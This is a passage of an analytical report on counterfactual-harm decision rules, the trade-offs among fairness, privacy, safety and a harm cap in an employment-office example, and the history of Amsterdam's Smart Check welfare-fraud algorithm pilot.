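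- **The ideal rule of someone who knew the harm rates.** In A-recent, wrongly giving the course could cost 0.20 per person and wrongly withholding it at most 0.10, so the office withholds it there, and likewise in B-recent.

The method's recommendations for right heart catheterisation also varied substantially with the comparison and the weight on harm. A contract that specifies only that "harm counts double, and the office shall assume the worst" therefore does not settle what to decide for half the jobseekers.

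### Russian roulette

Suppose someone has to play Russian roulette with a gun that kills one player in six, and may switch to a gun that kills one in seven. Anyone would switch, but *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2025) shows that following an asymmetric utility can mean keeping the first gun.

If the two guns are independent, 30 of 42 players would survive with either gun and one would die with either. Six would die only with the old gun, and five only with the new one. If saving a player earns half a point and killing one loses a full point, switching to the new gun gives an average score of (6 × 0.5 − 5)/42 = −1/21 per player. The negative score favours keeping the old gun, even though seven players die with it and only six with the new one.

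Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to use random potential outcomes, which treat each player's outcome as a matter of chance instead of a fixed fact about that player. Switching then raises everyone's chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, so it makes nobody worse off. The gain is 1/42, which gives a score of +1/84 at half a point per life saved.

Gelman and Mikhaeil think asymmetric utilities, which give extra weight to harm, can still make sense in some cases. In another example, an antidote to a deadly snakebite fails in the one-sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the one-seventh with a different, unrelated condition. Doctors can't test for either condition and can use only one antidote. The numbers are the same as in the roulette case, but here switching kills particular people whose genes would have let them survive with the old antidote.

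The line between the two cases isn't always clear. In another example, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by six, but could arrange to lose those whose number is divisible by seven instead. Each customer's fate is fixed, but the company learns nothing relevant about the customers from these numbers, so it could make sense to treat the losses as random.

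Mara's cell probably combines luck with lasting differences between people. In the earlier example, 100 of the 250 people in A-recent already have a job interview, and the course lowers their chance of work from 90% to 70%, while raising the chance of the other 150 from 40% to 70%. If everything else is luck, the course gains 45 jobs in the second group and loses 20 in the first. With losses counted double, the course scores 45 − 40 = +5 for the cell. The office would get the same score by counting only the 20 people whom the course must harm however the figures are interpreted. Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is therefore close to calculating average harm separately for each kind of person.

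*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends the original scoring by applying the roulette numbers to a bail hearing. A judge can release a defendant or demand cash bail. About 83% of defendants would avoid rearrest if released, and about 86% would with bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks it is worse for the state to cause harm by coercion than to fail to prevent a crime could reasonably choose release, even though more people would be rearrested.

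Many people would agree with that judge, but the example doesn't show that the judge needs a counterfactual utility. Bail is a burden on everyone who has to pay it or stay in jail. A judge who considers that burden worse than 1/42 of a rearrest per defendant also chooses release. Koch and colleagues themselves note that an ordinary utility that gives such a burden enough weight can favour the riskier option.

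Their objections to random potential outcomes are more convincing. One is that the remedy isn't unique, because the original scoring covers only people who certainly live or certainly die, and it can be extended to chances of survival in many ways. If the new gun gets half a point whenever it gives the better chance and loses a point whenever it gives the worse one, switching scores +0.5. If the chances are multiplied together instead, which is equally faithful to the original scoring, switching scores −1/21 again.

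They also show that with two options, under mild conditions, the remedy leads to the same choices as an ordinary utility, so the extra weight on harm makes no difference. This is true once the office can tell different kinds of people apart, because it can then give each kind the better option. The weight can still matter when the office has to treat them alike. For example, if losses counted triple in Mara's cell, the course would score 45 − 60 = −15, and everyone in the cell would get counselling.

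### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud found a different problem, which arises only when there are at least three options. In their invented tuberculosis example, a patient with a latent infection can receive strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or no treatment. From worst to best, the six possible outcomes are death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects and a cure without them. The last three columns of the table give each treatment's average score under three ways of scoring the outcomes.

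| Treatment | What happens to patients | Scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Scores 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | Scores 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 are cured with side effects | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 are cured without side effects | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

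Now compare the treatments two at a time, and prefer the one that leaves more patients better off than the other would:

- Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for 50% to 67% of patients.
- Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for 50% to 67%.
- No treatment is better than weak antibiotics for 67% to 83%.

A doctor who follows this rule moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. Economists call this danger a money pump, because someone who pays a small fee for each switch ends up back where they started, but with less money. The first comparison is a tie only if strong antibiotics would cure everyone who would die untreated. The second is a tie only if strong antibiotics would lead to extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis in everyone whom weak ones would cure. If the outcomes are independent, the winning shares in the three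 comparisons are 58%, 58% and 69%.

The circle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much they gain or lose. Expected utility accounts for the size of gains and can't produce a circle, because it gives each treatment a single number. However, that number depends on scores that somebody has to choose. If the scores are the places from 1 to 6, all three treatments tie. The other two sets of scores rank the treatments in opposite orders. Sawant and Stensrud say that suitable scores can produce any order.

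When the only outcomes are a job or no job, and helping and harming count equally, preferring the option that leaves more people better off is the same as preferring the one with the higher employment rate, so these preferences cannot form a cycle.

### What the axioms rescue

The standard test of consistent preferences comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out four axioms in the 1940s. A consistent person can compare any two gambles, and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a gamble between A and a third option to the same gamble with B in place of A. Small enough changes in the odds don't reverse a strict preference. Anyone who satisfies these axioms acts as if maximising the average of some utility.

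Koch and colleagues prove that counterfactual utilities pass this test if the things people compare include what would have happened under the other options. "Strong antibiotics instead of no treatment" and "strong antibiotics instead of weak ones" are then different things, even though the patient takes the same pills and has the same result. The three comparisons in the tuberculosis example therefore never rank the same pair in conflicting ways. The preferences form a circle only when somebody applies them to realised outcomes pair by pair, keeping the name of the treatment but dropping the "instead of".

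The same proof counts against random potential outcomes. Suppose that switching guns would save everyone in one town and kill everyone in another, and that a rule gives the new gun half a point if it raises the average chance of survival and zero otherwise. The rule favours the new gun in the first town. But in a population with 40% from the first town and 60% from the second, the new gun lowers the average chance of survival, so it scores zero, the same as if everyone came from the second town. The rule then gives no weight to the people the new gun saves, which violates the axiom about gambles.

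Koch and colleagues recommend comparing all three treatments at once if a doctor has to choose among them. This always gives a ranking without circles, but the ranking of two treatments can depend on a third. For example, suppose a treatment earns a point for each alternative that would have left the patient worse off, and the outcomes are independent. The averages are then 1.11 points for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak antibiotics. If nobody had developed weak antibiotics, strong antibiotics would average 0.58 and no treatment 0.42, so removing the lowest-ranked treatment reverses the order of the other two.

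People seem to care about outcomes they could have had. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility function that depends only on the money received fits both choices, but Koch and colleagues show that one that includes regret does. This helps explain how people behave, but it doesn't show that an employment office should decide by anticipated regret, since the jobseekers live with the results.

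The proof rebuts the charge of contradiction, but a consistent rule can still be bad. Keeping the deadlier gun satisfies every axiom if the player's preferences include the deaths that the other gun would have caused. Koch and colleagues accept that the scoring makes no sense in that setting. They argue that statisticians should find the best decision for a given utility and leave the choice of utility to the people responsible. On this view, the drafter has to choose the utility.

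### Which scores data can settle

Even a perfectly consistent score is of little use if nobody can calculate it. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove exactly which scores data can settle. For two options, the score must have this form:

*score = a(decision, outcome with counselling) + b(decision, outcome with the course) + k(both outcomes)*

Such scores are called additive. The term *k* may depend on both outcomes together because it is the same whatever the office decides, so it cancels out when the office compares two rules. Each of the other terms depends on only one outcome. A trial estimates how many people find work with counselling and how many with the course, which is enough to calculate the averages of *a* and *b*.

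A score that counts harm double isn't additive. It penalizes giving the course to people who would have a job with counselling but not with the course, so the office has to know how many people would have that combination of outcomes. Koch and Imai prove that if a score isn't additive, some pair of decision rules will compare differently in two populations that produce identical data. This holds even with unlimited data from a perfect trial.

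An office could instead penalise unnecessary courses. Suppose it deducts 0.2 points whenever it sends someone on the course who would have found work with counselling. In A-recent, 70% find work with the course and 60% with counselling, so the course scores 0.70 − 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.58 and counselling scores 0.60. The office can calculate both scores and would choose counselling. In A-long-term, the course scores 0.46 and counselling 0.20, so it would choose the course.

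This penalty can replace the doubling of harm, but it measures something else, because it also applies to people who would have a job either way and lose only their time. Koch and Imai show that, with two options, every additive score ranks decision rules the same way as some score based only on what actually happens. Here, the equivalent score counts a job found through counselling as 1.2 jobs. The office would be expressing a preference for counselling, which it could state openly without mentioning counterfactuals.

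With three or more options, an additive score can give rankings that no ordinary score reproduces in general. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release a defendant, order supervision or detain them. The judge's score can include a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision, and a separate one for detaining someone who would have committed none if released. Each penalty depends on only one alternative outcome, so it can be estimated from data. But an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented can't be estimated this way, because it depends on the outcomes under both release and supervision.

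Koch and Imai also provide a procedure that checks, without using any data, whether a proposed score is additive. A drafter could require the supplier to run it before anyone pays for a trial.

### Should unseen outcomes count at all?

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn argue that such decisions should not use counterfactuals at all. They say it makes no sense to treat both potential outcomes as real unless the present state of the world fully determines the future. Even then, they argue, a doctor has to decide with the information available and gains nothing by imagining what more information would reveal.

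They add that a trial and a survey rarely cover people who are similar enough to combine the two in an estimate of harm. Even very similar trials can enrol different kinds of patients. In the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical plans. The patients in the two parts differed at the start, and results differed between the parts even among those who took lumiracoxib.

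Dawid and Senn's ethical objection is simpler. Given the same information about each patient, choosing the treatment with the better average result leads to the most recoveries, so any rule that chooses differently must lead to fewer. In Mueller and Pearl's example, a drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. A doctor who gives harm three times the weight of benefit compares 63 (three times 21) with 49 and withholds the drug, so 21% of the men recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

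Mueller and Pearl had already illustrated their main reason for looking beyond averages with a drug trial in which 10% of patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug might have no effect on who dies, or it might save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. If it also relieves pain, Mueller and Pearl expect everyone to take it in the first case, but many people to avoid it in the second.

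This is weak advice for a patient who knows nothing more. The risk of dying is 10% with or without the drug in both cases, so the pain relief comes at no extra risk. The difference between the cases matters much more to researchers. If the drug saves some people and kills others, some characteristic of the patients may predict who will benefit, and finding it could save lives. There is no such characteristic to find if the drug doesn't affect anyone's survival. Evidence of harm can therefore justify more research even when it shouldn't change today's decision.

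Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, proposes a compromise on whether counterfactuals have any meaning. He agrees with Dawid that the world need not be deterministic, but argues that claims about what would have happened can still have probabilities. If a model includes every real cause of an outcome, only chance remains, and the potential outcomes are independent. For a jobseeker with a true 60% chance of work with counselling and 70% with the course, the probability of harm from the course, meaning that they would find work with counselling but not with the course, would be 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%.

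An employment office will never have a complete list of causes, so it can't use this calculation for Mara. The compromise also doesn't settle how much harm should count. For the two guns, it gives a 5 in 42 chance of being killed by the switch. That same figure led to the absurd recommendation to keep the deadlier gun, and it is a poor reason to do so even if the probability is meaningful.

### With one fixed baseline

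A contract that compares every option with the same baseline avoids the circle, because each option then gets one score. In the tuberculosis example, the baseline also determines which treatment comes first (leaving aside possible ties):

| Baseline | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Strong antibiotics | No treatment | Weak antibiotics |
| Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Strong antibiotics | No treatment |
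| Weak antibiotics | No treatment | Weak antibiotics | Strong antibiotics |

The danger returns if the baseline is "whatever we do now", because a clinic that kept adopting the best treatment and making it the new baseline would cycle through the same treatments. This is another reason to define the baseline by a date, as in "the counselling offered on 1 January 2027".

If the baseline is whatever an office currently does, a no-harm rule can give inconsistent decisions even with two options. Suppose the mix with harm is the true one in Mara's cell and harm counts double. An office that now gives counselling would help 75 people and harm 50 by switching to the course, for a score of 75 − 100 = −25, so it keeps counselling. An office that now gives the course would help 50 and harm 75 by switching to counselling, for a score of 50 − 150 = −100, so it keeps the course. Both offices follow the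 rule, yet they treat identical jobseekers differently. If the contract names counselling as the baseline for both, both should give counselling.

Fixing the baseline doesn't solve the roulette problem, which arises even with only two options, or make doubled harm measurable. It also doesn't remove Dawid and Senn's ethical objection that giving harm extra weight may mean fewer people find work. But anyone who gives harm extra weight has already accepted this possibility, so the objection doesn't prove them wrong.

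Whether a no-harm rule is worth the benefits it gives up depends largely on what the people concerned would choose. A snakebite patient who doesn't know their own genes has a better chance with the new antidote, and would presumably ask for it. Likewise, suppose Mara knew that the course raised employment in her cell from 60% to 70%, and had no interview lined up or other reason to expect a worse result for herself. The office would then have a hard time justifying a refusal to give her a place for her own protection. The case for giving harm extra weight is stronger when the office makes the course compulsory, because then she can't turn down the risk.

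## Combining the requirements when they conflict

A no-harm rule can be hard to justify even when it is the only rule. In practice, software also has to be fair, diverse, explainable, accountable and safe. These requirements apply to different things, so a system can easily meet one and fail the others. Robodebt, for example, used a rule that anyone could understand, but it failed the other requirements.

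| Requirement | What it is a property of | Data it needs | Can a test settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A comparison of groups | Decisions and group membership, and for some measures outcomes or response types | Yes for selection parity, but not for measures based on response types |
| Diversity | A set of people or systems | The members' characteristics, or linked decisions from several agencies | Yes, once the contract names the characteristic |
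| Explainability | One decision and the person reading about it | The rule, or permission to run altered files | Yes, by planting mistakes and counting how many readers find them |
| Accountability | An organisation and those it answers to | Contracts, logs and appeals | Partly, because a duty can exist on paper and fail when somebody needs it |
| Safety | A system over many decisions | Rates of failure and loss, often with a comparison group | Yes, if there are enough cases and a limit set beforehand |
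| Harmlessness | One person under two possible decisions | Both potential outcomes | Rarely, because the data usually give only a range |

Harmlessness overlaps with several of the other requirements. A safety limit covers many of the same losses, but it limits only their total. Principal fairness depends on the same unobserved response types, and liability often requires the same comparison with what would otherwise have happened. A counterfactual explanation sounds similar, but it describes what would happen if the person's file, rather than the decision, were different.

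### Conflicts between pairs of requirements

Cresswell examined every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty (whether the software reports how sure it is). In each pair, methods for improving either property could damage the other.

Protecting privacy can make software less fair. During training, the records the software predicts worst usually have the most influence on its next correction. A common privacy method limits each record's influence and then adds random noise. Suppose each record from a small group has an influence of 4 and every other record has an influence of 1. A limit of 1 removes three quarters of the small group's influence, so the software keeps making mistakes about its members.

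Privacy and robustness also conflict. Cresswell cites examples in which private training raised the success rate of attacks on a model from 19% to 95%. In another study, researchers tested six defences against manipulated inputs, and all six made it easier to work out whose records the model had learned from.

Fairness and uncertainty requirements could easily conflict in an employment office. Suppose the software gives caseworkers a shortlist of possible reasons why a client can't find work, and the list must contain the right reason 90% of the time for both group A and group B. If the software has less information about group B, it needs longer lists for B. People choose more accurately from short lists, so the equal guarantee can lead to worse decisions about B.

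Cresswell looked only for negative interactions, so the review shows that conflicts are common but not how large they usually are. Simpler software avoids some conflicts. For example, a points rule that officials wrote by hand has no training records to leak. In other cases, Cresswell advises developers to retest every requirement after each change, not only the one they were trying to improve.

### Whether the conflicts have a common cause

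Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these conflicts come from incompatible demands for stability. Fairness requires the software's output to stay the same when a person's group changes. Privacy requires it to stay the same when one person's record is removed from the training data, and robustness requires it to stay the same when the software is used in a new setting. Explainability requires it to respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. But software trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps it predict, including patterns that these demands rule out.

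They propose finding out what causes what, then blocking only the unwanted influences. They illustrate this with a simulated hospital system that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. Age affects patients' laboratory results, which the system is allowed to use, and their type of insurance, which it isn't. Each hospital's records also have quirks that help predict readmission there but not elsewhere.

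Forcing the predictions to ignore age also suppressed the laboratory results, which substantially reduced accuracy. Adding noise to all the data also reduced accuracy, and attackers could still infer people's insurance. A model that used a causal diagram to drop the unwanted variables did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with only partial causal knowledge outperformed it at a hospital whose data the researchers had held back.

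The test favours the causal model because the fairness score measured how little the predictions depended on insurance, which that model had already dropped. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this one simulation to illustrate their argument clearly. They also accept that some conflicts are disagreements about values, which causal knowledge can clarify but not remove.

The training example contains a conflict of that kind. With 250 places, ranking people by risk favours B and ranking them by gain favours A. An office that knew every cause of unemployment would still have to choose between the two rankings. The theory also doesn't fit the conflict between a harm cap and fairness very well, because that conflict comes from missing information about individuals. If the office knew everyone's response type, it could leave out the people the course would harm and wouldn't need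 a cap.

### A harm cap and equal shares

In the worst case, sending all of B-long-term on the course harms 25 people and adds 50 jobs, and sending all of A-long-term harms 50 people and adds 75 jobs. If at most 50 people may be harmed, the best rule is therefore the one described earlier, which sends all of B-long-term and half of A-long-term. It adds 50 + 37.5 = 87.5 jobs. But it fails selection parity, because 50% of B and only 25% of A get the course.

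To satisfy parity, the office has to send the same share *s* of both long-term cells to the course. The worst-case harm is then 25*s* + 50*s* = 75*s*. Setting this equal to 50 gives *s* = 2/3, so a third of each group gets the course. The number of extra jobs is (50 + 75) × 2/3 = 83.3, about four fewer than without parity. People in A-long-term gain 12.5 jobs and people in B-long-term lose 16.7.

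| Rule, with a cap of 50 | Share of A and B selected | Most the course could harm in A and B | Extra jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 25% and 50% | 25 and 25 | 87.5 |
| Cap and an impact ratio of 0.8 | 31% and 38% | 31 and 19 | 84.6 |
| Cap and parity | 33% and 33% | 33 and 17 | 83.3 |
| Cap, parity and at most 25 people harmed in each group | 25% and 25% | 25 and 12.5 | 62.5 |

The cap alone gives the groups equal possible harm but unequal numbers of places, and parity does the reverse. Adding a limit of 25 for each group means another 21 fewer jobs. Requiring the possible harm to be exactly equal would reduce the number of extra jobs further, to 58, because the office would have to give some of B's places to B-recent, where the course might harm more people.

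The conflict also depends on how strict the cap is. With a cap of 75, the best rule sends both long-term cells in full, so it already satisfies parity. Before deciding which requirement to weaken, a drafter should check whether a slightly looser cap would remove the conflict.

The law may settle this case first. The rule with 87.5 jobs gives a place to every long-term unemployed person in B but only half of those in A, so it treats people differently because of their group. The parity rule can give every long-term unemployed person the same two in three chance. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that Dutch law forbids, with few exceptions, using a protected characteristic as an explicit factor in such decisions. If A and B were ethnic groups, the office would probably have to use the parity rule and accept the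 loss of four jobs.

Equal shares can also reduce the total benefit, even without a harm cap. In the surgery example from Plecko and Bareinboim, operating on everyone above a certain level of illness means treating 75% of the men and 25% of the women. In their model, this saves about 125 of every 1,000 patients. Operating on the most severely ill half of each sex would make the shares equal but save about 116. Plecko and Bareinboim suggest tracing why the benefit differs between groups, then letting decision-makers judge which reasons are discriminatory.

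### Ways to settle a conflict

The simplest method is to rank the requirements in a fixed order. Cresswell recommends settling this order with developers, users and the people affected before development starts, which makes it harder to change the priorities later to suit a result. But applying the order strictly can lead to absurd decisions. If avoiding harm always comes first, the office can't offer the course to anyone, because the course might harm someone in every cell. A workable order has to state when each requirement is met well enough to move on to the next.

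The office can instead set hard limits and pursue one objective within them. For example, it could maximize jobs while harming at most 50 people and giving both groups equal shares. An auditor can check such limits wherever the data allow, and nobody has to decide how many jobs fairness is worth. However, limits are often arbitrary, and several of them together can rule out every useful option. The office should therefore publish how many jobs are lost because of each limit. If the limit on harm were the only one, raising it from 50 to 51 people would allow five more people from A-long-term to take the course and add 1.5 jobs.

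Weights make the trade-off explicit. For example, the office could deduct a fixed number of jobs for each person the course might harm. But a small change in the weight can have a large effect on decisions. At 1.4 jobs per person, everyone in both long-term cells gets the course, while at 1.6 only people in B-long-term do. The drafter also has to defend the number, and few people have a clear view on whether it should be 1.4 or 1.6.

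Setting limits can still amount to assigning weights. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a rule maximising total welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum makes the same choices as one that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of listed features.

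They also applied their method to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Maximising total welfare left some people worse off than if the model had picked between answers at random. Minimum levels prevented this, but protecting those few people lowered average welfare. A loss here means getting an answer one likes less, which is much easier to measure than a lost job.

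Letting the affected people decide is appealing because they live with the results. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe voting rules under which nobody gains by misstating their preferences, such as picking a person at random and following their choice. That rule can lead to a very bad outcome when most people slightly prefer an option under which a few others would lose a lot.

A vote on parity in the training example would have a related problem. Parity raises the chance of a place from 50% to 67% in A-long-term and lowers it from 100% to 67% in B-long-term. If the 500 people in these two groups voted in their own interest, they would split evenly. The other 500 jobseekers, who get no place under either rule, would decide the result.

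Setting hard limits and pursuing one objective within them is probably the best choice for most offices, because outsiders can see what the office promised. The people affected should help set the limits before anyone knows the results. They should also be able to object to the whole project, since no method for balancing requirements shows that the software is worth having. Nor can a fairness measure replace the judgement of whether a disadvantage is justified. According to Weerts, a neutral rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group needs a legitimate aim and suitable means, the disadvantage must be in proportion to the aim, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it.

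### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to meet most of the usual requirements at once with Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. The software scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged some for staff to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit homes unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of errors and save €2.4 million a year.

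To make the software explainable, the city used a type of model designed to be easy to understand. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also gave journalists the code. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry explains that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

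For fairness, the city chose to equalise the share of each group that the software wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
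| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures but better on the last. The city's measure made the gap look fairly small. By that measure, they were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the figure is 70% if we count only people who needed no investigation.

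The city first ran the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against non-Dutch people and men, whereas caseworkers had more often wrongly flagged Dutch people and women. To correct the model, the city reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to others. It did the reverse among cases that had not merited investigation.

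This removed most of the gap between nationalities on the city's measure. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as one would expect from the mathematics of competing fairness measures. The gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, also grew.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients, did not. Its comments persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022, however, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the software disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and Open Research Amsterdam later described the council's role as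 "valuable input".

### What the pilot found

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The model may have flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for a flag too low, which it could easily have corrected. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, a 22% gap would be about 1.4 standard errors, which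 is too small to rule out chance.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. No pilot could prove that a model doesn't discriminate at all. A contract should instead state the largest acceptable gap and how many cases the office needs to rule out a larger one.

The city also missed a chance to measure counterfactual harm. For past applications, it could have compared the model's flag with the caseworker's decision about the same person and counted the people whom the model wrongly flagged and the caseworker had left alone. Unlike Mara's missing job, both decisions were observable. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer make this comparison.

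De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff.

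Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) abolished the Participation Council. The proposal was made within weeks of the pilot's end, but the reasons may have been unrelated to Smart Check.

### What critics and defenders concluded

Defenders of Smart Check point out that stopping it did not remove bias. The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, said returning to caseworkers was also a decision, although the city hardly treated it as one. Jiahao Chen, who advises organisations on AI ethics, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

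This is a good argument for testing caseworkers, but not for continuing with Smart Check, which the pilot had not shown to be better. The tests were still useful because they revealed a bias in the old process. Such evidence is rare, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of systems that governments actually use.

Critics think the city tried to solve the wrong problem. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart warned that equal results by nationality could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women. Amnesty International (2023) considers it practically impossible to develop algorithms free of bias or discrimination. Caseworkers probably can't be free of them either, so this argument is not enough to choose between algorithms and caseworkers without evidence of how much harm each does.

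Weerts takes a middle position in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. She thinks such software could work in some cases, but doing it properly may cost so much that the money would be better spent on preventing fraud. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. If it made a mistake, someone would get an unnecessary letter instead of an unannounced visit.
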